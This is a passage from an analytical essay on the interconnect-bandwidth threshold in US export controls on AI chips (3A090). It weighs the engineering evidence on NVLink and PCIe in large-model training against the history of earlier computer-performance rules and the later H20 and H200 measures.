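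Training requires several times as much memory, because the software also stores a more precise copy of each parameter and running averages used to calculate how far to adjust it next. A 2021 paper from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues), reports that a trillion-parameter model's saved state took up 13.8 terabytes, or about 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, GPT-3 needs about 2,400 gigabytes during training, which would fill the memory of 30 A100s even without any intermediate results.

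Even with unlimited memory, a single chip would be too slow to train a model as large as GPT-3. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that one V100 would take about 288 years to train GPT-3, and that 1,024 A100s could do it in 34 days. Chips that share a job on this scale have to exchange results, and how much they exchange depends on how engineers divide the work.

### Three ways to divide a model

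In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different examples. Each calculates corrections to the model's parameters, and the chips then average these corrections across all the copies to keep the copies identical. They do this once per batch, the set of examples processed between updates.

Pipeline parallelism works more like an assembly line. A language model is a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each chip takes a few consecutive ones. It sends only the output of its last layer to the next chip, so little data moves between chips. The main drawback is idle time. The later chips wait for work when a batch starts, and they finish first because the chips calculate corrections to the model in reverse order, from the last layer to the first. With *p* stages and a batch cut into *m* pieces, the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the useful computing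 time, or about 11 percent for eight stages and 64 pieces.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying by large tables of parameters, and each chip holds a slice of every table. A slice produces only part of the answer, so the chips must add their partial results before continuing. They do this twice per layer in the forward pass, which produces the model's output, and twice more in the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters.

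The chips usually have to wait for these additions, because the next calculation needs the result. This makes tensor parallelism much more sensitive to slow links than the other two methods. Engineers still use it because a single layer of a large model can be too big or too slow for one chip, and because a pipeline with too many stages leaves chips idle.

### The cost of adding up partial results

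Data and tensor parallelism both rely on an operation called all-reduce, in which each chip starts with its own table of numbers and ends up with the sum of all the tables. In the ring method, each chip sends data only to the next chip in a circle. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the data traffic of language models, contrasts this with the less efficient method of having every chip send its whole table to every other chip. Nvidia's communication library uses the ring as one of its standard methods (*Demystifying NCCL*, 2025).

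With *N* chips, the software cuts each table into *N* pieces. A chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After *N* − 1 steps, each chip has one finished piece of the sum. Another *N* − 1 steps carry the finished pieces around the ring until every chip has them all. Each step moves one *N*th of the table, so the total time is:

time ≈ 2(*N* − 1)/*N* × *S*/*B*

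*S* is the size of the table in bytes, and *B* is how many bytes per second a chip can send in one direction. For an A100 using NVLink, *B* is 300 gigabytes per second, half the figure BIS counted. The formula ignores the short delay at the start of each step.

The formula shows why data parallelism can work over a fairly slow network. Narayanan and colleagues ran a model of GPT-3's size on 1,536 A100s, with 16 copies of the model each spread over 96 chips. If the corrections are 16-bit numbers, each chip holds about 3.6 gigabytes of them and must send about 6.8 gigabytes to combine them with those from the other copies. A network connection with 25 gigabytes per second in each direction could send that much in about 0.3 seconds, while a whole batch took about 20 seconds at the reported speed.

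Tensor parallelism is much more demanding. Suppose eight A100s share one layer of GPT-3 and process 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The model represents each token by 12,288 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, the table that the chips must add up is about 50 megabytes. With eight chips, 2(*N* − 1)/*N* is 1.75, so each chip sends about 88 megabytes per exchange. This takes about 0.3 milliseconds over NVLink and 2.8 milliseconds over PCIe, which carries 32 gigabytes per second each way.

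These times matter only relative to the time the chips spend computing. For *s* tokens and a width of *h* numbers per token, Narayanan and colleagues count 24*sh*² + 4*s*²*h* operations in the forward pass of one layer. That is about 7.6 trillion operations here, or 0.95 trillion per chip. If an A100 runs at half its peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the computing takes about 6.1 milliseconds. The table adds the two exchanges that the forward pass requires.

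| Link | Speed each way, GB/s | Two exchanges, ms | Exchanges as share of forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100's NVLink | 300 | 0.6 | 9% |
| A800's NVLink | 200 | 0.9 | 13% |
| PCIe slot | 32 | 5.5 | 47% |
| One 200-gigabit network card per chip | 25 | 7.0 | 54% |

Over PCIe, the chips spend almost as long exchanging data as computing, and the layer takes 1.7 times as long as it does over NVLink. Communication takes a slightly smaller share of a complete training step, because the backward pass does twice as much computing as the forward pass for the same two exchanges. The software also often repeats the forward pass to save memory. With the backward pass and the repeated forward pass included, communication takes about 7 percent of the time over NVLink and 40 percent over PCIe.

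This calculation assumes that the links reach their advertised speed and that the chips do no computing during an exchange. The result does not depend much on how many passages the chips process at once, because computing and traffic grow together.

The first assumption overstates how fast both kinds of link run in practice. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured all-reduce among four chips on several machines. It reached about 50 gigabits per second on an older generation of PCIe and about 1,500 on newer Nvidia chips with 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink. The measured speeds differ by a factor of 30 and the advertised speeds by only 12.5, partly because chips on PCIe share some of the paths between them. But the fast links needed messages of 128 megabytes to reach full speed, which are larger than those the chips send in the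 example.

Measurements on real clusters are close to the calculation. *FLUX* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports tests of GPT-3 and another large model, Llama-2, with eight chips sharing each layer. On A100s with NVLink, communication took about 8 to 11 percent of training time. On A100s with PCIe, it took 40 to 75 percent of the time in training and in reading a user's prompt. The paper also presents software that overlaps communication with computing, which removes the second assumption. The software made training on the PCIe machines up to 1.24 times as fast, which recovers only part of the time lost to the slow links.

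Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across models of 1.5 to 145 billion parameters. Tensor parallelism took 10 to 45 percent of the time for a training step, while data and pipeline parallelism together took about 1 percent. For the larger models, tensor parallelism also accounted for more than 99 percent of the data sent.

The engineering premise is therefore sound for this kind of training, but performance does not drop sharply at 600 gigabytes per second. Going from the A100's NVLink to the A800's makes the layer in the example only about 4 percent slower. The large slowdown comes at much lower bandwidth, between NVLink and PCIe. BIS has an engineering reason to distinguish NVLink from PCIe, but not to put the threshold exactly at the A100's speed.

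### What engineers had shown by 2021

The Megatron-LM paper is the best public record of what specialists knew about large-scale training before the rule. Narayanan and colleagues published it in April 2021, about 18 months earlier. They ran Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training language models, on Selene, an Nvidia supercomputer. Each of Selene's servers has eight A100s joined by NVLink and eight network cards that each carry 200 gigabits per second.

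The tests covered models from 1.7 billion to a trillion parameters, on 32 to 3,072 chips. The smallest model ran at 44 percent of the chips' peak speed. The largest ran at 52 percent, or 502 petaflops across the whole cluster. The largest cluster had almost a hundred times as many chips as the smallest but used each one slightly more efficiently, because bigger models multiply larger matrices, which keeps the chips busier. Training the trillion-parameter model in full would take an estimated 84 days.

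To achieve this, they matched each kind of parallelism to the links available. They used tensor parallelism within a server, over NVLink, and pipeline and data parallelism between servers, over the slower network. In a test with 64 A100s and a model of about 162 billion parameters, performance was best when each layer was split across eight chips, the number in one server. Splitting layers across more chips would have sent the tensor traffic over the network. Poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed, even on Selene, which has a very fast network.

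Narayanan and colleagues also tested ZeRO-3 without tensor or pipeline parallelism. ZeRO-3 spreads the parameters over all the chips, which fetch them from each other when needed, so it sends much more data between servers. For a model of GPT-3's size and a fixed batch, speed per chip fell from 144 to 44 teraflops as the number of chips rose from 384 to 1,536. With their own combination of methods, the drop was only from 153 to 141 teraflops.

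An official who read this paper would have had good reason to associate NVLink with training very large models. But most of its authors worked for Nvidia, which sells the technology, and they didn't run the same models on A100s without NVLink. The paper shows how to use fast links well but doesn't measure how much worse a large cluster would do with PCIe alone. It also attributes the results to fast links both inside and between servers, and warns that a slower network would make it harder to add chips.

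### Why simulations exchange data constantly

Physical simulation splits space across chips instead of splitting a model. To calculate the flow of air over a missile, for example, a program divides the surrounding air into small cells and works out how each one changes over a short time step. Each change depends on the neighbouring cells, so if different chips hold neighbouring blocks of cells, each chip needs the values along the edges of its neighbours' blocks before it can take the next step. A simulation may take many thousands of steps.

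A chip simulating a block of 512 cells on each side handles about 134 million cells, of which about 1.6 million lie on the block's six faces. If each cell has five 64-bit numbers, for density, energy and momentum in three directions, the chip sends about 63 megabytes of face data per step. The transfer takes 0.2 milliseconds over an A100's NVLink and about 2.5 milliseconds over a 200-gigabit network card.

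Adding chips makes the problem worse. If eight times as many chips share the same volume, each block has 256 cells on a side. Each chip then does an eighth of the computing but sends a quarter as much data, so traffic doubles relative to computing. At some point the chips spend so much time waiting for data that adding more hardly speeds up the simulation.

Many simulations also need small exchanges among all the chips at every step, for example to determine how long the next step can safely be. These exchanges involve very little data, so the delay before a message arrives matters most. The interconnect threshold in 3A090 measures only the amount of data transferred per second. A chip could meet that threshold and still be part of a machine that is poor at simulation because messages take too long to arrive.

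Supercomputers built for simulation do not necessarily have more bandwidth than AI clusters. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) compares Nvidia's standard A100 server with a server from Frontier, the American machine that was the world's fastest supercomputer when BIS issued the rule. The A100 server has nearly three times the bandwidth between its chips and twice the bandwidth to the network. Frontier's MI250X chips still meet the rule's interconnect threshold, because BIS added up the bandwidth of all of a chip's links. But if a leading simulation machine could work with less bandwidth than an A100 server has, the A100's link speed looks like a better marker for AI training than for weapons simulation.

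### The slower network between servers

The interconnect test's main weakness as a test for clusters is that it does not measure the links between servers. An A100's share of the network between servers is usually only a twelfth of its NVLink bandwidth. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) gives a similar or larger gap for more recent machines, with 300 to 450 gigabytes per second inside a server and 6.25 to 50 outside it. When chips exchange data in a ring that spans several servers, the slowest link limits the whole ring.

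A chip must do enough arithmetic for each byte it exchanges, or the link will slow it down. For an A100 running at its peak 16-bit speed, *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) puts this minimum at 484 operations per byte over NVLink and about 5,800 over a 200-gigabit network connection. The GPT-3 layer in the earlier example involves about 2,700 operations per byte sent or received, so it can run efficiently inside a server but not across several of them.

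A cluster can therefore run inefficiently even with the fastest links inside every server. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on as many as 2,048 H100s, all with full-speed NVLink. They used a form of data parallelism that spreads the parameters over the chips, much as ZeRO-3 does. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the work done per chip fell by 37 percent because the chips spent more time waiting for data, while each chip's power use fell by only about 6 percent. They concluded that faster chips would bring only marginal gains without better networks and more memory.

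*Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) also suggests that training speed depends on the links between chips, although its figures are projections. In its model of GPT-3 training on H100s, replacing the ordinary network between servers with NVLink switches doubles the speed. The rule's chip entry treated an H100 the same regardless of which network its owner used.

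BIS could hardly have fixed this in an entry for individual chips. The network card is a separate product, and an A100 usually reaches it through PCIe. So does a gaming card. The RTX 4090 and the A100 have the same 64 gigabytes per second of PCIe bandwidth, and their owner could connect either of them to the same network. At that level the two chips look alike. The difference on their data sheets is NVLink, so a test of chip-to-chip bandwidth had to rely on it to tell them apart. (Google's TPU v4 is an exception, since its own links join it to thousands of other chips.)

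Fast links inside each server also help make up for the slower network between servers. When eight chips share a layer, all eight end up with the same output, and a simple program would send eight identical copies to the next server. Narayanan and colleagues instead had each chip send one eighth of the output through its own network card, and the receiving chips reassembled the pieces over NVLink. This made training up to 11 percent faster in the cases with the most traffic. In effect, NVLink lets a cluster treat each server as one large chip, which leaves the network fewer separate units to connect.

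Buyers who paid for eight chips with full NVLink were usually paying for network connections as well. Nvidia's standard A100 server came with nine network cards of 200 gigabits per second, far more than a machine working alone would need. A speed of 600 gigabytes per second could therefore identify a chip made for clusters, even though it was not the speed of the cluster's network.

The association was not perfect. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, describes an exception, a cluster in China that dates from 2021. It has 10,000 A100s as PCIe cards, with eight cards and only one 200-gigabit network card per server. Most of the models its builders had in mind had fewer than a billion parameters, so they judged that PCIe would be enough. They put its performance at about 80 percent of that of Nvidia's standard servers, for about half the total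 cost. However, that comparison rests largely on how fast single chips multiply matrices, so it is weak evidence of how much slow links reduce performance.

When large language models became important, the company bought NVLink bridges to join its cards in pairs, mainly to make tensor parallelism more efficient. With these bridges, it trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 chips at 91 percent of the efficiency it had with 64. An and colleagues had designed the cluster to save money and had written their own software to get around the limits of PCIe, so their decision to pay for faster links is good evidence that large language models benefit from them. The case also shows that a buyer can build a very large cluster first and later add fast links only between pairs of chips.

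### What a moderate cut in link speed costs

Nvidia's two chips for China, the A800 and H800, both had 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink, but the same link speed slows a faster chip more. At 16 bits, an H100 computes about three times as fast as an A100, so at half of peak speed it finishes its share of the example layer in 1.9 milliseconds instead of 6.1. With the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink, the two exchanges add 0.4 milliseconds. With the H800's 400, they add 0.9, and the layer takes about 21 percent longer, compared with 4 percent for the A800. Chang and colleagues also found that communication took a large share of the time on H800s, and attributed this to the chips' fast computing.

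A fixed interconnect threshold does not adjust for this ratio. A link speed of 400 gigabytes per second is nearly adequate for an A100 but a real constraint on an H100. Engineers can also choose a model design that relies less on the slower link.

One such design is the mixture of experts, which many developers have adopted since the rule. It replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces the computing needed per token, but the experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to them and back. *MixNet* (2025) found that this traffic took 42 to 58 percent of training-step time in one model and up to 68 percent in another. Much of this traffic may cross the network between servers, where a faster NVLink helps less.

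Software can hide most of this delay by letting the chips compute on one part of the batch while they exchange data for another. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that this overlap cut the time lost to expert traffic from 30–40 percent of a training step to under 5 percent. But the chips had to reserve some of their processing units to manage the transfers, which made their matrix multiplications roughly 20 percent less efficient.

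DeepSeek's experience with the H800 is the best evidence on how much a moderate cut in link speed matters in practice. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's reduced NVLink made it inefficient, and that it fitted each server with eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second to compensate. Moving data to and from the experts would have taken about as long as the computing, so DeepSeek wrote software to overlap the two, limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. The cluster ran at about 44 percent of its 16-bit peak, the same as the lower end of the Megatron-LM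 results. This comparison somewhat overstates the H800s' efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which can run twice as fast. DeepSeek also did not repeat the training on H100s, so it is unknown how much of the effort and lost computing was due to the slower NVLink and how much to the ordinary network, which H100s would have needed too. But the cut clearly did not prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model.

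On small machines, switching from NVLink to PCIe can make almost no difference. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) compares the two links on a computer with four Nvidia RTX A5000 workstation cards. Moving two running instances of a model from NVLink to PCIe changed their output by about 2 percent on average, and both links carried data at the same rate at the message size involved.

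## How other US rules treat links between chips

US export controls took account of the links between processors three decades before 3A090. From 1991 to 2006, exporters rated computers with a formula that gave a machine less credit for its processors if the channels joining them were slow. The government then took link speed out of its main formula for computers, put it into 3A090 in 2022, removed it a year later and used it again in 2025 against one Nvidia chip. Officials never explained why 3A090 included a link-speed threshold, but their explanations for some of the other changes give a few clues.

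### Composite theoretical performance

The 1991 formula measured composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the Commerce Control List, contains the whole calculation in its 2001 version. An exporter worked out how fast each processor calculated, *R*, and adjusted the result for the length of the numbers, *WL*, in bits:

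TP = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96)

The adjustment is 1 at 64 bits and one half at 16 bits. The exporter then added up the processors, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

The coefficients depended on the connections. Processors that shared a memory counted at 0.75 of their performance. If they had separate memories and exchanged data over channels, the coefficient for processor *i* was:

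Cᵢ = 0.75 × min(Sᵢ/20, 1)

Sᵢ is the combined maximum data rate, in megabytes per second, of all the channels connected to that processor. The 0.75 fell in steps to 0.30 for processors beyond the 256th, presumably because it is hard to keep so many busy at once.

The table applies the formula to 16 identical processors of 40 Mtops each, with separate memories.

| Links per processor, MB/s | Coefficient | CTP of the machine, Mtops |
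|---|---|---|
| Local area network only | Not added | 40 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 152.5 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 265 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 490 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 490 |

Faster links raised a system's rating, but only up to a link speed of 20 megabytes per second. By 2001 even the discount for slower links had mostly lapsed. The second to twelfth processors counted at 0.75 regardless of link speed if each was faster than 50 Mtops, and ordinary desktop processors were already much faster than that.

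CTP and 3A090 both combine computing power with link speed, but they treat slow links differently. Slow links lowered a machine's CTP rating, though never below that of its fastest processor, whereas 3A090 exempted any chip with slow links, however fast it computed. The H800's computing power was more than three times the 3A090 compute threshold, so that alone would have put it over the limit if BIS had adapted the CTP formula to AI chips.

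The 2001 list also had thresholds for links themselves. Entry 4A003.g covered equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. It exempted the buses inside a computer and "network access controllers", which include network cards. The entry therefore covered the network between machines, which 3A090 did not measure, but excluded some of that network's most common parts. The entry was still on the list in October 2023.

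A weaker entry, 4A994.c, is closer to the 2022 test. It covered circuit boards designed to combine processors if they could work in groups of 16 or more, or if their channels to other processors carried more than 40 megabytes per second in total. Like 3A090, it compared the total bandwidth of a component's links with a fixed number, but either property alone was enough to control a board. The 2022 threshold of 600 gigabytes per second is 15,000 times as high.

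A similar test for single chips, in paragraph 3A991.a.3, covered microprocessors with ports linking them directly to other, parallel microprocessors at 2.5 megabytes per second. BIS put its lower tier of AI chips into the same entry in 2022, as 3A991.p, so the drafters almost certainly saw the old test.

### Why link speed dropped out in 2006

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control group, had agreed to the previous December. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that CTP had become hard to calculate and overrated machines built from cheap, widely available processors relative to specialised supercomputers. CTP also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which every cheap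 processor could by then do quickly. BIS said this could overstate a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

BIS had considered keeping link speed. It reported that people had suggested alternatives to CTP since 1999, including formulas with "memory and/or interconnect bandwidth". It rejected them all because they raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

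BIS avoided the second problem in 2022 by using advertised figures, but the first recurred almost immediately. A commenter asked how to add up a chip's transfer rate, and BIS gave no usable answer.

APP is a simpler sum:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + …

*R* is now a processor's peak rate at 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. The weight, *W*, is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) says the result does not depend on memory or on input and output.

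Links still mattered in one respect, because they determined which processors an exporter added together. Under the guide, exporters added up all the processors in a cluster if it used a proprietary high-performance network, but counted only the fastest server if it used a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. Two of the guide's examples use AMD processors that run at the same speed. A cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet scores 0.00624 weighted teraflops, no matter how many servers it has. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 such processors and Cray's own network scores about 6.4, roughly a thousand times as much. The main control threshold at the time was 0.75.

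This distinction reflected US ability to control the machines as much as their performance. BIS pointed out that China already had clusters of ordinary parts among the world's 500 fastest computers, so requiring a licence for such systems would have achieved little. China could not easily copy a machine with a proprietary network. Officials in 2022 also wanted to restrict technology that was hard to replicate, and NVLink was proprietary, so they may have had a similar reason to consider links. But they set a threshold for speed and did not mention whether the link had to be proprietary.

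By 2022 the treatment of standard networks was out of date for AI. Under the 2006 guidance, 640 A100 servers joined by InfiniBand get the same APP rating as a single server. BIS abandoned that approach in its new supercomputer control, which covers machines joined by such networks. APP also ignores the low-precision arithmetic that AI relies on. BIS had removed this arithmetic from the formula in 2006, saying that including it had "no offsetting benefit to national security".

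AMD (2026) was still publishing APP figures for its server processors in April 2026. Officials had repeatedly raised the APP threshold as computers improved, and a commenter on the October 2022 rule gave it as 29 weighted teraflops, soon to be 70. Estevez said BIS did not expect to keep raising the AI chip threshold in this way.

### Whether the 2022 drafters used the older rules

The 2022 rule reused some of the language of CTP and APP. Under CTP and APP, an exporter assumes that processors can run at the same time if the manufacturer says so "in a manual or brochure", and under the 2022 notes, exporters take a chip's speed from the same sources. When an operation mixed operands of different lengths, CTP used the longest, much as the 2022 score does. For certain special processors, CTP multiplied the number of results per second by their bit length and divided by 64. The bits × TOPS score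 uses the same method without the division.

*Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on measuring computer performance, describes CTP and APP as part of a long series of corrections the US government has applied to raw operation counts. The compute threshold in 3A090 also belongs in that series.

The source of the interconnect threshold is less obvious. A commenter on the 2022 rule advised the Bureau of Industry and Security to borrow measures from existing entries for programmable chips, including 3A001.a.7. That entry covers a field-programmable device if its serial links together carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction, or about 125 gigabytes per second counting both directions. The entry's name for this measure begins with "aggregate one-way", and the 2022 phrase "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" looks like a variation on it. This is only a resemblance, and no official has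 said what the test was modeled on.

BIS's technical advisory committee on information systems, made up of industry and government members, devised APP and drafted the 2006 guide. BIS says it consulted its advisory committees before the October 2022 rule, and it later worked with this same committee to rewrite the compute score.

Basing thresholds on products was also an established practice. In 2006, BIS converted one of the lower CTP thresholds to APP by calculating the APP of Intel's 386, a chip at about the old level, and rounding up. The Wassenaar members based another threshold, 0.04 weighted teraflops, on forecasts of coming processors, such as an Intel Itanium that would score 0.0384. Officials followed the same practice in 2022 when they started with the A100, but they rounded down, which put the A100 over the threshold.

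The drafters therefore probably knew several ways of measuring links and built a new test from familiar parts. None of the older rules explains why the new one required a chip to meet both thresholds. CTP used links to adjust a machine's rating, and the 4A994.c test for circuit boards used them as an alternative ground for control. Neither exempted a component with enormous computing power because its links were slow.

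### What the October 2023 revision reveals

When it revised 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it had learned that certain chips the entry did not cover could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did. That description fits the A800, whose slower links added only about 4 percent to the time for the GPT-3 layer in the earlier calculation. But BIS did not name the A800 or say that the interconnect test had been a mistake, and the phrase could also refer to smaller chips that had been below the compute threshold.

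BIS renamed the compute score "total processing performance" and kept the threshold of 4800. It also added lower thresholds for chips with high performance density and divided the entry into two tiers.

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2400 to under 4800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
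| 3A090.b | 1600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS meant the density thresholds to stop buyers from ordering a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that, "if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips". This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the cluster reading of the 2022 rule. If BIS had still believed that only chips with very fast links could work together effectively, it would have had less reason to worry about buyers combining weaker chips, whatever their links. By 2023 it evidently thought that a buyer with enough money and chips could combine them effectively, since it described second-tier chips as ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems.

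The new rule also needed separate provisions for consumer products. In one of them, BIS excluded chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres and have a score below 4800. BIS needed this exclusion because it had lowered the compute thresholds for dense chips. The 2022 compute threshold would not have covered the excluded chips anyway, so the exclusion does not replace the interconnect test. The provisions are often taken as a sign that the interconnect test had been protecting consumer products, which is therefore only partly right.

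The better evidence is a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing. It allowed an exporter to send a consumer chip with a score of 4800 or more to China after notifying BIS, unless officials objected within 25 days. BIS described the exception in a heading as being for "Consumer-Grade ICs With AI Capabilities", although it also covered the data-centre chips in the second tier. The RTX 4090, one such consumer chip, came under the entry once BIS removed the interconnect test, and the exception gave exporters a way to keep selling such cards under supervision.

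So the interconnect test shielded powerful consumer cards, and BIS still saw a case for treating them leniently after it dropped the test. That makes it more plausible that officials wanted the 2022 rule to spare those cards, but BIS could have discovered the problem only when it drafted the revision.

One weakness of the replacement is that whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres depends partly on how the manufacturer describes it. The interconnect test did not have this problem, because an exporter can read a transfer rate from a data sheet. If officials in 2022 wanted to separate gaming cards from data-centre chips without relying on marketing, a link-speed threshold was a simple way to do it.

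In the 2023 document, BIS mistakenly told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate in 3A090, which is evidence against this. The reply may have survived from a draft in which BIS kept the test. That would fit The Wire China's report that the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia go on selling something like the A800 until other agencies refused. The reply may also be a simple error in a very long document.

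### The H20 and fast links without much computing power

After the revision, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has a compute score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just low enough to stay out of both tiers. Nvidia had reduced the A800's link speed and kept its computing power, but for the H20 it reduced computing power and kept the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink. It also gave the H20 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about twice the A100's.

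On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department also restricted AMD's MI308. The following month, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, slightly less than it had first expected.

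The August 2022 letter had used a joint test of computing power and links between chips, but the only reason Nvidia reported was a general concern about military use. In 2025 the government defined the restricted chips by their bandwidth and gave supercomputers as the reason, which is the most explicit official connection between the two. A Chinese buyer would need about 4,500 H20s to reach the 32-bit threshold in BIS's definition of a supercomputer, a number that a large technology company could easily afford.

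The 2022 test, by contrast, controlled only chips that met both thresholds, so slow links could exempt a chip with great computing power. It would also have exempted the H20, whose links were fast enough to meet the old transfer threshold but whose compute score was only half of what 3A090 had required. In 2025, fast links could bring a chip under control even if its computing power was modest.

BIS deliberately left memory bandwidth out of the transfer rate in 2022, but in 2025 the government listed it first, probably because running large models had become much more important. To produce each word of an answer, a chip normally has to read all the model's parameters from memory. Reading a 70-gigabyte model takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and about 34 on the faster version of the A100. The H20 can therefore be about twice as fast when serving one user at a time, although it does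 fewer than half as many operations per second.

Links between chips also matter for running a model when it is spread over several chips. CSET's *A Growing Yard*, an article on how the controls affect ordinary processors, notes that moving data between chips can be a particular problem when running a model, because users expect a quick reply. The 2025 concern about interconnect bandwidth may therefore have had little to do with training, the use that best explains the 2022 threshold.

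The government soon softened its position and began to issue licences for the H20 in July 2025. The next month, the Trump administration announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that a few of Nvidia's customers had licences, but that no regulation had yet put the payment into effect. Officials probably did not consider the H20's bandwidth an intolerable danger, since they agreed to the sales so quickly.

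### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again paired a compute limit with a second limit, this time on memory bandwidth. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is just under both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS probably again chose numbers to fit a product.

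The rule also contains the clearest definition of link speed that BIS has published for AI chips. "Interconnect bandwidth" is the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including a "system peripheral bus" such as PCIe but excluding links to other chips in the same package. The definition repeats the central words of the 2022 test and settles that PCIe counts, as Biren and Intel seem to have concluded. An exporter must declare the figure, and an independent US laboratory must confirm it before shipment.

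But BIS set no limit on interconnect bandwidth in this rule. The H200 has the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth as the H100, and is far above both of the 2022 thresholds. BIS had already written the definition and arranged for the testing, so it only needed to specify one more number to add a limit. It limited memory bandwidth instead, and did not explain why either.

| Measure | Second parameter | Which chips get the stricter treatment |
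|---|---|---|
| 3A090, October 2022 | Links between chips | Those that reach both thresholds |
| H20 requirement, April 2025 | Memory, links or a combination | Those that match the H20 on bandwidth |
| Review policy, January 2026 | Memory | Controlled chips that reach either limit |

The 2025 and 2026 measures suggest that officials found a compute threshold alone inadequate, because Nvidia could design a useful chip just below it. That is a good argument for a second parameter in general, but not for the one in 3A090. A second parameter closes this gap only if it can cover chips that the compute threshold misses, and the 2022 interconnect threshold could only exclude chips that met the compute threshold.

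The later measures are also weak evidence of what the 2022 drafters believed. A different administration adopted them, after two rounds of chips designed for China and after running large models had become a major use of AI chips. They show that in 2025 the US government considered link speed relevant to supercomputers. Officials in 2022 may well have thought the same, but the H20 letter can't establish that or explain the figure of 600.

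The January rule also limits quantity directly, which 3A090 had not done. For each product, the total computing power a company ships to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. This cap addresses the size of Chinese clusters regardless of how their chips are connected. BIS said the more lenient policy was necessary to secure the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads the agency, said in a press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

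The lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, and that a 25 percent import duty introduced at the same time covers chips with similar but not identical parameters. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where the government could collect the duty.

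Few H200s reached China under this arrangement. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China then approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James reported in August that the US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

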